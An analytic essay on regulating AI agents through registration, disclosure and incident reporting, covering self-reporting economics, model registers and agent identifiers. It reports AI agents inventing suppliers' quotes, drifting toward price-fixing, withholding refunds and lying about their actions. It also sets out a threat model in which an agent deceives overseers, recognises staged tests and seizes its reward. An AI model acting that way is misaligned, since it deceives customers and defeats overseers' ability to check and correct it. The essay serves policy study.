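# Whether AI agents can be regulated through registration, disclosure and reporting

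## What governing AI agents by report assumes

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes a goal, plans how to reach it and acts through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card, with little step-by-step human direction. Several new laws and many proposals try to govern these systems by report, which means that someone tells an overseer what an agent is, what it can do or what it has done. An overseer is a person or public body with the right to receive such reports and act on them. Shareholders have long monitored managers in a similar way, through audits and company reports. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) draws on that precedent, since people who delegate work to an agent also need a way to know how it is going.

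### An agent that runs a shop

Researchers have no agreed test for when a system counts as an agent. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it makes and revises its own plans, and the more directly it acts instead of advising a person. A program that carries out an intrusion is therefore much more of an agent than a chatbot that suggests hacking tactics.

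A sliding scale suits researchers better than legislators, because a reporting duty needs a threshold. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, set one. To qualify, a system had to, among other criteria, make at least three tool calls reliably on its own, choose its own tools and have write access to a computer. A law that used the same threshold would probably cover many trivial uses.

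Suppose someone gives an AI agent a payment card and tells it to run an online shop at a profit for a month. The agent chooses the goods, builds the site, writes to suppliers, sets prices and answers customers. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, already runs trials like this with real businesses. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models devise their own online businesses and compete for real profit, so far with little success. One site, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how the company also gave $100,000, a credit card and a physical shop to Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude model.

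A consumer-protection office would want to know who is responsible for the shop, which model runs it and how much the agent may spend, and would care little about the profit figure. It would also need a record of what the agent did, for instance whether it paid customers their refunds and told suppliers the truth. Andon Labs has seen agents fail on both counts in a simulated contest between vending businesses. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when it bargained with suppliers. At one point it identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute, but it later moved toward similar schemes. Over six runs it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

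An overseer might also ask whether the people who deal with the shop know that an AI runs it. Luna did not initially tell job applicants that an AI would be their only boss, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). This seems typical, since most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued do not disclose by default to users or third parties that they are AI.

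### Who could report, and by what means

Three parties could tell an overseer about the shop. The developer, which trained the model, knows how the model performed in testing. The operator, the person or firm that set the agent to work, knows what the shop is for and can read its bank statements. The agent observes its own actions most closely and could report on them every evening. A self-report is a report by any of these parties on its own conduct.

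The developer and the operator are often different companies. Nearly all the agents in the index run on one of three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so a firm that sells or uses an agent has usually not trained the model inside it. The company that knows the model is then different from the one that knows the job. Some laws use "deployer" for the operator, while Chan and colleagues use it for the company that runs the system and serves it to users, which in 2024 was typically the developer. Whoever runs the model can see all its inputs and outputs, but may keep no record of them because business customers increasingly ask for a promise not to.

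The means of reporting also differ. Registration is a duty to enter a model, company or agent in an official record before it may lawfully operate. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed registers of both models and agents. Disclosure is a standing duty to publish or hand over information, such as safety test results, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An incident report is a notice to an authority or a victim that a defined harmful or dangerous event has occurred, such as the shop leaking its customers' card numbers. Even a complete register would not include the invented quotes, and an incident report could cover them only if somebody had noticed them and the law counted them as an incident.

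### Four conditions

All of these duties assume that informing an overseer about an agent gives the overseer some control over it. This is true only if the reporter knows what happened and has reason to report it truthfully. Someone else must also be able to check the report, and an overseer must receive it in time to act.

Reporting assumes that someone knows what an agent did and why, and this knowledge is less reliable than it looks. Luna, an AI store manager, is watched unusually closely. Its operator says that it monitors every interaction and analyses the traces. Yet *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts only after someone reminded it of a policy that it had written and forgotten. An agent that forgets its own policies cannot give a reliable account of its decisions. An employee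 quoted in Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* described having to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things. Luna had also posted an employee's salary in a public channel on the shop's messaging system.

Andon Labs could catch such slips because its researchers read the messages. An ordinary shopkeeper who bought an agent to save time would read far fewer. Chan and colleagues point out that users without the relevant expertise may not notice a malfunction. They add that an agent can start other agents to do parts of its work, and that nobody had a method for detecting this when they wrote. The detection lag is the time between an event and its recognition by the party that has a duty to report it. A legal deadline that runs from discovery begins only after that lag.

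A reporter who knows what happened may still prefer not to disclose it. In one run of a simulated vending business, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. If the business had been real, its operator would have kept the savings and had little more reason than the agent to disclose them. Michael Cohen and co-authors go further and argue that a capable enough agent would have reason to mislead the people who test it.

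Checking a report requires a record that the reporter does not control. For the shop, this could be the bank's ledger or the inbox of a supplier who received the false quotes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps an incident monitor. One entry, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), describes Luna as having lied about its actions in the store. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage and warrants some caution, but it describes the kind of case that checks are meant to catch, in which the agent's account differs from the facts.

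Governing by report also assumes that reports arrive in time to act on them. Agents can take several consequential actions in quick succession before any human notices, and a monthly report on a shop that is open for only a month arrives after the shop has closed. Even early notice is of little use if the office receiving it has nobody to read it or no power to stop the agent.

These conditions interact. An operator who expects a bank statement to expose a false return has a reason to file a true one, so good checks can partly make up for weak motives to report honestly. An absent or powerless overseer is much harder to make up for, because meeting the other conditions then produces only accurate records that no one acts on.

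### Why governments start with reporting

A government has to decide what "safe enough" means before it can license AI agents, and which dangers are real before it can ban them. It can require reporting while people still disagree about both, as long as they accept that the government should know more than it does. Recent US policy fits this explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift in focus between two presidents, from AI safety, such as whether a system's behaviour matches human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. Both presidents still signed orders that sought information from developers.

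The other reason is that outsiders know so little about the safety of agents. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes an earlier edition of the index, which covered 67 agents. Fewer than 20 percent of developers had disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10 percent had reported a safety evaluation by an outside party. In the later edition, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. They gave the 30 companies four weeks to correct the record, and only four offered substantive comments. A blank entry may mean that a company kept a test private or that nobody ran one. A duty to answer might reveal which is true when reading more web pages will not.

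President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, created such a duty for the most powerful models. The text in the Federal Register (2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require continuing reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", general models with possible uses in serious attacks. The companies had to report on three matters:

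- their training activities, planned or under way, and how they protected them
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and any steps taken in response

Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their existence, location and power. The order thus required companies to report what they were best placed to know, but not what an agent did once somebody put it to work. A shop of the kind described above would therefore not have appeared in the reports, even if its model had crossed the threshold.

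Companies began reporting in January 2024 under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president impose certain controls on industry. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* reports that industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation. The department declined to say which companies the rules covered, so outsiders could not tell whether every company that owed a report had filed one. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

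Trump's June 2026 order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out licensing. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to gain visibility without a formal approval process. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. It also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the government has not relied on information alone. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report.

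### Three ways to make an agent visible

The 2023 order dealt with models before release. Chan and colleagues turned to agents already in use, because users can alter a model, connect it to new tools or give it instructions that pre-release tests did not cover. They define visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how, and they assess three ways to get this information.

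An agent identifier is a durable label that links an agent's actions to the agent and to whoever is responsible for it. In the shop, it might be a few lines attached to each order the agent sends a supplier. The designer has to decide which actions carry the label, who can read it, and whether it identifies a specific agent or only shows that an agent was involved. The label can also link to an "agent card" that lists details such as the underlying model, the agent's permissions and the name of its user. If a customer complained of a scam, a regulator could match the label on the payment to the card and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut the agent down.

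Real-time monitoring means automatically inspecting an agent's activity as it happens, with the option of stopping it. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit, because each decision must be immediate. Some problems are visible only across several agents. For example, one shop raising its prices looks innocent, so a monitor would have to compare many shops to detect possible collusion. Monitoring can be done without storing anything, which makes it easier to reconcile with customers' privacy.

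An activity log is a record of what an agent did, in order, including the tools it called and the results. It can also include the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts or answers. Investigators can use the log to trace a harm to a particular choice by the user or the agent. The company running the agent and the companies whose tools it uses can each keep a log, so the operator's log can be checked against, for example, a payment firm's. Because some harms surface slowly, logs may have to be kept long after the agent has stopped running. Longer and fuller logs also reveal more about the people the agent serves.

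Chan and colleagues do not call for their measures to be adopted immediately, and they say that visibility "is not by itself sufficient", because the people an agent harms may have no power to intervene. The measures would help most with knowing what agents do and checking what is reported, but keeping a log does not give anyone a motive to hand it over.

### Where the reporter is missing or the overseer is unclear

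The scheme is easiest to picture when a known company runs the model. However, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. If the shop's owner runs such a model on a private computer, no outside company sees its inputs or outputs, and the owner can remove the developer's safeguards. Chan and colleagues suggest that firms renting out computing power could instead look for very large deployments, and that banks or websites could refuse agents that lack a trusted identifier. A counterparty check would legally require those who deal with an agent or model to verify its registration first.

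Reporting is also harder when an agent operates across borders. An online shop can have its developer in one country, its operator in a second and its customers in twenty more, and each country may define incidents differently and have different rules on who should be told. Kolt asks in which jurisdictions anyone could be criminally liable for an agent's actions, but doesn't answer the question. According to the OECD entry, a system error led Luna to try to hire someone in Afghanistan, even though it has a fixed address in San Francisco and Andon Labs legally employs its staff.

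## Why a company or an agent would report against its own interest

A company that reports an incident gives the authorities evidence against itself, and if it stays silent they may never find out. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows when a rational violator would report anyway. The answer depends on the size of the penalty and the odds of getting caught, so it applies readily to an AI company but is harder to apply to an AI agent, which has no money to lose.

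### The self-reporting model

The model begins without any reports. An authority examines people at random, each with probability *p*, and anyone it finds to have committed a harmful act pays a penalty *s*. A person who weighs only expected gains and losses commits the act if its benefit is at least *p* × *s*. The authority then makes an offer: whoever owns up pays a smaller penalty *r* and escapes examination. A violator accepts if

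*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

With a $1 million penalty and a 10 percent chance of detection, a violator would accept a certain fine of up to $100,000.

The authority does best to set *r* equal to *p* × *s*. Breaking the rule then costs as much on average as before, so the same people break it, but the authority no longer has to examine those who have confessed. Violators who dislike risk also gain, because they pay a certain fine instead of risking a larger one. But the authority must keep examining people who report nothing, because if *p* fell to zero, no violator would have a reason to pay any fine.

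Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that many real violators keep quiet. Sometimes the discount for reporting is too small given the chance of being caught. Some people underestimate the penalty or don't realise they have broken a rule, like a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is regulated as toxic. Others know that they are unlikely to be caught. AI developers may well be in that position, since outsiders can confirm little about a company's internal use of AI beyond what it chooses to disclose, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out.

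### A $1 million fine

The penalty is only part of what a report costs. A company that discloses an incident may also lose customers and face lawsuits. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes an imbalance: the organisation that shares an incident bears the cost in bad publicity, while the benefits go to everyone who learns from it. If *D* stands for this cost of disclosure, which is an addition to the original model, the company reports when

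*r* + *D* ≤ *p* × *s*

California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million while debating the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Suppose that disclosing a serious incident would cost a firm with $500 million in annual revenue $30 million. This hypothetical cost is only 6 percent of the firm's revenue for the year.

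Even if the state waived the fine for firms that report, this firm would lose $30 million by reporting and would risk a fine of at most $1 million by staying silent. The table shows how the comparison changes with the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Expected fine for silence | Fine needed to make reporting pay | Expected cost of silence if exposure also costs $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
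| 5% | $50,000 | $600 million | $3.05 million |
| 25% | $250,000 | $120 million | $15.25 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $60 million | $30.5 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $30 million | $61 million |

The firm would stay silent if the fine were its only reason to report, even if it were certain to be caught. The original $10 million cap would not have changed that. If the chance of detection were 5 percent, the fine would have to exceed the firm's annual revenue to make reporting worthwhile.

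The last column is more realistic, because a company caught hiding an incident also suffers bad publicity and lawsuits, probably worse than if it had reported the incident. If exposure costs $60 million, twice as much as a voluntary report, reporting is cheaper once the chance of detection reaches about 49 percent. If exposure costs $30 million, the same as a voluntary report, the chance must reach about 97 percent. The extra damage from a cover-up therefore matters far more than the fine. According to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026), the firms that SB 53 covers in practice, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have revenues far above the threshold. The fine is therefore even smaller beside their other costs.

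A legislature could raise the fine, make detection more likely, or make disclosure less burdensome. SB 53 addresses detection by protecting employees who reveal violations or evidence of critical risks. In a release published by the California State Senate, the bill's sponsor stresses that the bill creates no new liability for harms caused by AI systems, so any fear of being sued over those harms has to come from existing law.

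*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* is more optimistic and argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports. A false statement leaves a written record that regulators can use later, and companies can assemble much of a report from documents they already produce. This is plausible for routine disclosures, where *D* is small, but less convincing for an incident nobody outside the company knows about, because a company that files no report makes no false statement for regulators to find.

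### Pilots and Volkswagen

US aviation lets people report their own mistakes at little risk to themselves. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and hazards confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules, generally waives fines and licence suspensions for an inadvertent violation if the pilot sent a report within ten days. In the model's terms, *r* and *D* are both close to zero. Having NASA run the system also helps, because NASA cannot punish pilots. The FAA first tried to collect the reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confide in an agency that could ground them.

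The aviation bargain does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. An overseer also learns about hazards in general from the reports, but not which operator to stop. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) proposed a similar system in which AI developers would report anonymously to a trusted third party. Without it, each developer would hesitate to go first because it could not trust its competitors to share their own failures. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, and the details of an incident could easily identify the model.

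Volkswagen faced the opposite incentives. For years it sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Admitting this would have meant fixing or withdrawing the cars, and laboratory tests were unlikely to reveal it. Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and published the discrepancy in 2014, but Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

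The penalties against Volkswagen were enormous, but the prospect of them had not led the company to report promptly. Independent measurement, followed by the threat of losing access to the market, changed its position. An overseer of AI agents that can only impose a capped fine has no independent measurements and cannot threaten to block market access.

### The reward for not looking

The discussion so far has assumed that the company knows about its own incident. Stanford Law School notes that SB 53 gives a developer fifteen days from discovering an incident to report it. The deadline therefore never starts for an incident the company doesn't discover.

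Suppose the same firm could monitor its agents thoroughly for $2 million a year, with a 20 percent chance of finding a reportable incident that would cost $30 million to disclose. Monitoring would cost it $8 million a year on average, including disclosure. If it did not monitor, and outsiders exposed one such incident in twenty at a cost to the firm of $60 million, its expected loss would be $600,000 a year. It would owe no fine for failing to report, because it would have discovered nothing. Monitoring would pay only if early discovery saved the firm more than $7.4 million a year in other losses.

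Companies in other industries already avoid learning too much about their own failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, describes how firms and their insurers sometimes turn to lawyers instead of safety engineers after something goes wrong, then suppress the findings of an investigation to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and predicts the same for AI.

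One remedy is to require companies to monitor for incidents, so that failing to look is itself a violation. Lawmakers could also count the reporting deadline from when a reasonably careful company would have found the incident. Either rule needs a standard of care, because even a company that searches can miss incidents. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first scan for one set of incidents missed one of four, and that its offline monitoring does not cover all internal use of its models.

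The other approach is leniency. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours in which companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them could receive reduced penalties or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. In the example above, forgiving the fine is worth at most $1 million to the firm, so leniency would also have to cover lawsuits. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes protection from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, along with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. But immunity from lawsuits can leave victims to bear the loss. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence while leaving them free to prove the harm in other ways.

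A company would also report more freely if reporting did not get it investigated. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models banks that share suspicions of money laundering. Truthful reporting is each bank's best response under certain conditions, including that banks are rewarded for accuracy and that investigations follow from the pooled signals of many banks, so that one bank's report hardly affects its own costs. The pooling condition fits AI poorly. There are only a few large developers and each reports on its own models, so a report will usually lead investigators back to the company that sent it.

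### When the agent is the reporter

An agent that reports on itself might avoid some of these problems, since it has no shareholders or legal department. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) examines AI agents through the economics and law of delegation, which deal with any "agent" who acts for someone else, the "principal". Employers and clients have long had to rely on people who know more than they do and may want something different.

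The problem of hidden information also arises with AI agents. The owner of an online shop cannot easily tell in advance whether an agent will run the shop well, or afterwards whether it did so honestly. The common law requires human agents to tell their principals material facts, but Kolt points out that researchers cannot yet establish reliably what an AI agent "knows". Agents also need discretion, because an instruction to make a profit cannot specify how to deal with every supplier and customer. They need it when they report too, because they have to judge which of their thousands of actions an overseer would want to hear about.

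A human agent must put the principal's interests first, but a company that builds AI agents has commercial interests of its own, and its agents may not serve only their users. Perfect loyalty to the user would not help a public overseer either, because an agent loyal to a dishonest shopkeeper would keep the shopkeeper's secrets. Kolt therefore argues that AI agents should serve wider interests than those of the person giving the orders.

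The usual remedies for disloyalty work poorly on AI agents. A bonus or a fine has no obvious effect on an agent that does not value money. Designers could make it value money, but that would create the conflict of interest that the law of agency tries to prevent. Agents also often fail because they lack competence, and no reward will make an agent report an error it hasn't noticed. Monitoring is expensive when agents work faster than people can follow. Other AI systems could monitor them, but those systems may fail in the same ways.

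Kolt also sees ways in which AI agents are easier to oversee than human agents. Developers can keep activity logs, read an agent's chain of thought, and run experiments on it that nobody could run on an employee. The people and companies that build and use agents can still be penalized, and Kolt would hold them liable.

A penalty for an agent need not be money, however. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models an agent that proposes actions and justifies them to a checker, which audits some of the justifications. The agent gains *V* if the checker accepts an action that breaks the rules and loses *L* if an audit exposes the false justification. If honest and false reports take equal effort to produce, honesty pays when

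*p* ≥ *V* / (*V* + *L*)

where *p* is again the chance of detection. If the loss equals the gain, the checker must catch half of all false reports. If the loss is nine times the gain, a tenth is enough. A designer who controls what the agent is trained to value could thus get honest reports from fairly light auditing. The formula treats *p* as fixed by the auditor, though, and a sufficiently capable agent might find ways to lower it.

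### An agent that plans around its overseers

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) bases its argument on that possibility. It concerns long-term planning agents, which are AI systems designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal best over a long period. Its central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a method that teaches a system to choose actions that earn a numerical reward.

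Suppose humans control an agent's reward and will withhold it if the agent misbehaves. The agent can earn reward by doing what they want, or it can take control of the process that delivers the reward and prevent anyone from interfering again. If it plans far enough ahead and has a good chance of success, it can expect more reward from taking control. Honest reports to its overseers would spoil the plan, so the agent has reason to deceive them until it can act.

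Cohen explained the assumptions behind this argument on a Center for AI Policy podcast. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and seek information whenever doing so is worthwhile. It must also consider it possible that tampering with its reward would benefit it, and be able to test this without losing much. A successful takeover must also be possible. The argument therefore does not cover every AI agent. For example, it does not apply to a design Cohen has proposed, in which an agent works in a sealed room and cares only about the reward it receives before the door opens. Cohen also thinks systems that only imitate people would be much safer.

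In that 2024 interview, Cohen described chatbots as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came mainly from imitating human text. That is less reassuring now, because developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning to train agents for long tasks. The main dispute is still whether such training produces a system that pursues reward in every situation or one that only has a set of habits that earned reward in training.

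Ordinary safety tests may not reveal whether an agent is dangerous. Testers cannot safely give a dangerous agent a real opportunity to escape control, so they have to stage one. An agent that recognises the staging will behave well, since it expects to be released only if it passes. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised emissions tests, but a capable planner could arrive at the same strategy by itself. Cohen warns that staged tests might work for years on weaker systems and then fail on the first one that recognises them.

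Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the ban once scientists knew how to make such systems safe. The ban would also stop many useful and harmless agents, which Cohen accepts because nobody can tell in advance which ones are harmless.

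### Agents trained to obey the law

A less drastic answer is to give agents a motive to be honest that does not depend on rewards from their overseers. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that in high-stakes settings, such as government work, the law should require developers to design agents that rigorously obey a broad set of laws. Such an agent would serve its user but refuse illegal orders, and it would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The law would place duties on the agent directly. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), the proposal's central innovation is that an agent could bear legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

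An earlier forum post, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines a law-following AI as one that is motivated to obey the law whether or not its human principal wants it to. If a statute required agents to report certain incidents, such an agent would report them even if its operator preferred silence, and it would not need the promise of a reduced penalty. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents which merely do what their principals intend would lack a human's fear of prison or a damaged reputation, and treats this as a weakness that law-following design could offset. For reporting, it may also be a strength, because an agent with no career to protect has one less reason to hide a mistake.

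The proposal needs agents that understand the law and are inclined to follow it. There is good evidence that agents can understand the law. The workshop proceedings mention that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, when GPT-3.5 had managed no better than a B in 2022. But Claude Opus 5's behaviour over price-fixing in the vending contest showed that understanding the law does not guarantee obeying it.

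A reader of *Law-Following AI 1* objected that if developers could reliably make AI agents obey the law, they could perhaps make them obey human wishes too, and so make obedience to law redundant. O'Keefe replied that most people would still rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues add that democratically made laws are a more legitimate constraint than a developer's own moral principles. That is a good argument for designing agents to follow the law, but it does not show that developers can do so. According to the workshop proceedings, nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their principals intend.

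### The circularity objection

Overseers want reports from an agent because they cannot be sure it behaves well. If they can trust its reports only when they already know it is honest, reporting seems to depend on much of what it was supposed to establish.

A clean report reassures an overseer only to the extent that the overseer already trusts the agent to be honest. Suppose that an agent misbehaves on 1 percent of its jobs, and that an honest agent always admits it while a dishonest one never does. If the overseer is 80 percent confident that the agent is honest, a clean report lowers the chance of misbehaviour from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. If the overseer is only 20 percent confident, it lowers the chance to about 0.8 percent. The reduction may be even smaller in practice, because an agent that misbehaves on purpose is also more likely to lie.

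An admission of a false quote or a leaked password gives the overseer something specific to check, and it is useful even from an agent that often lies. Honesty is also narrower than good behaviour. If Kolt is right that many failures come from incompetence, an honest agent could fail often and still report the failures it notices. An overseer who asks for such reports relies on the agent's honesty, but not on the competence that is in doubt.

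The overseer's initial confidence must still come from something other than the agent's own word. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) accept this in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* when they call for verification that agents will obey the law before governments entrust them with power. For ordinary agents, an overseer could compare a random sample of reports with records that the agent does not control. If the sample is accurate, the overseer has some reason to trust the remaining reports, provided that the agent could not tell which ones would be checked. Otherwise, the agent could be honest only in the reports it expected to be checked, and the overseer would again depend on its word for the rest.

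For agents that capable, Cohen and colleagues would not rely on the agent's reports at all. They would still require developers to report, alongside the production controls. A developer secretly building a forbidden system would have a strong reason not to report it, so an overseer would need another source of information, such as the firms that supply the computing power.

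## Registering models and identifying agents

A company with something to hide has little reason to report it, but it still needs customers. A law that requires customers to check a register before they buy can therefore give the company a reason to register. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that states already register cars, pesticides, medical devices and companies, because a court or regulator can act only on what it can find. The United States has no comparable register for AI models or agents, although China has registers of algorithms and chatbots.

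### What a developer would file

Hadfield first proposed a model register in July 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Before deploying one of its most advanced models in a country, a developer would file:

- the model's size, measured by its parameters and by the computing power and data that went into training it
- the nature and sources of the training data
- the tests the developer ran on the model's behaviour and safety
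- what the developer knows about the model's capabilities and risks

Registration differs from licensing because the developer would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard. It would face penalties for fraud or an incomplete filing. The 2023 proposal set the threshold just above GPT-4, the largest model then available. Hadfield and her co-authors chose that threshold because governments lacked knowledge of models beyond it. They did not claim that danger began there. Such a threshold has to keep moving because a model that would have been unfamiliar in 2023 is ordinary now.

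Only the government would read the filings. Hadfield wants to build expertise inside government and leaves public transparency to other laws, which could run alongside registration. Officials could compare every developer's filings and, if one developer disclosed a dangerous capability, ask whether the others had tested for it.

If filings were secret, outside researchers could not catch false ones. Registrants would still be reporting on themselves, with weak incentives to be accurate. Even if the contents stayed secret, whether a model is registered would have to be public, or at least open to customers, for the rest of the scheme to work.

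### The buyer's check

Hadfield would penalize businesses that buy an AI model without checking that it is registered, just as employers face penalties if they hire someone without checking that the person may work in the country. This would spread enforcement across thousands of firms that have their own reasons to obey the law. A developer that skipped registration would lose customers even if no official had noticed. Foreign developers would also have to register to sell in the market.

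The check also lets the government take a model off the market by suspending its registration. Any business that kept buying the model would then be breaking the law, so sales should stop quickly without officials having to raid a data centre. Hadfield suggests that buyers' software might have to confirm a model's registration status each time it calls the model.

How quickly suspending a registration stops an agent depends on how often businesses check the register. If a suspended agent places one order a minute, it could place up to 1,440 more orders if its suppliers refresh their list of valid registrations once a day, but only about five if they refresh it every five minutes. However, frequent checks make commerce depend on the register staying online. When it fails, each business must either stop work or carry on without checking, and a rule that everyone must stop would let an attacker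 halt many businesses by disabling the register. Officials might also hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals and banks rely on, so suspension is probably most credible for models that few people use yet.

A check at the point of sale doesn't cover a developer that uses its own model internally, because there is no buyer to ask questions. Hadfield left open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should have to verify the model. She considered this less pressing because open models were then considerably smaller than GPT-4, but the best open models now trail the leading closed ones by only months.

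### Who answers for an agent

Registering the model would not help a supplier whom the online shop's agent had failed to pay, because the supplier needs a defendant and an address for the court papers. Companies must provide both when they register, so a creditor doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield argues that agents need public, durable and traceable identification for the same reason.

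The obvious defendant is the person who set the agent to work, but a supplier who has dealt only with the agent may not know who that person is. In mid-2025 this was a minor problem, because agents such as OpenAI's Operator needed the user to enter a name and card details for each purchase. Hadfield was then unsure whether more independent agents would be feasible. Luna, an agent that hires staff and runs a shop, has largely shown that they are.

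Lawmakers could make an agent's user or developer strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. Each agent would then need a public link to somebody a court could summon. Lawmakers could also let people sue the agent directly, which would require it to hold assets or insurance. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that the law will move toward allowing such suits, as it did for companies. The law changed for companies because tracing each transaction to individual members was expensive, and it seemed unreasonable to hold one member responsible for another's unforeseeable actions.

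Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish the kinds of identification each route needs. "Thin" identity ties an action to a human. "Thick" identity separates one agent from another as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved. In their hypothetical, a user lets an AI app improve a slow internet connection. The app starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The agents that probed the routers no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. It isn't clear whether the app and its copies count as one agent or eighteen.

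Their solution is an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Each of its acts must carry a digital certificate to have legal effect. The human owners are on record, which establishes thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to emerge from competition. An AI manager that shares the certificate with agents that have other goals will lose money and computing power, and badly run A-corps will go broke. Someone harmed by an A-corp could then sue it without first counting the AI copies inside it.

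This part of the argument is less secure because it requires agents that respond to losing resources, and Kolt doubts that a fine has any obvious effect on an agent that does not value money. A-corps that fail would also do their damage before they disappeared, and might not have enough left to pay for it. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that people could escape liability by shifting it onto an agent, and add that existing law may be enough to hold someone accountable. Argentina's Congress is nevertheless considering a proposal from President Javier Milei along these lines, and a Delaware proposal of July 2026 would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company". Tracing agents to people looks like the better first step, since even an A-corp needs a reliable record of its human owners.

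### Rewards for registering, or a gate before each act

A register can attract operators with benefits or shut out those who don't register. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) relies mainly on benefits and proposes three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration records details such as the agent's function and responsible deployer, and gives the deployer legal protections in return. The incentive is limited liability, which caps what an owner can lose, though courts could lift the cap in cases of abuse. Full registration adds a surety bond, which is money set aside for claims and would be held by a program on a blockchain. It also adds a dispute-settlement contract that both people and software can read.

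Werbach expects insurers to use these records to price the risk of agents, and expects demand for insurance to sustain the register without a government mandate. This could work well for a careful shopkeeper who wants cheap cover, but it gives a fraudster no reason to register. The liability cap can also leave victims without full compensation. If an agent with a $10,000 bond caused a $50,000 loss and its owner owed nothing more, the victims would bear $40,000.

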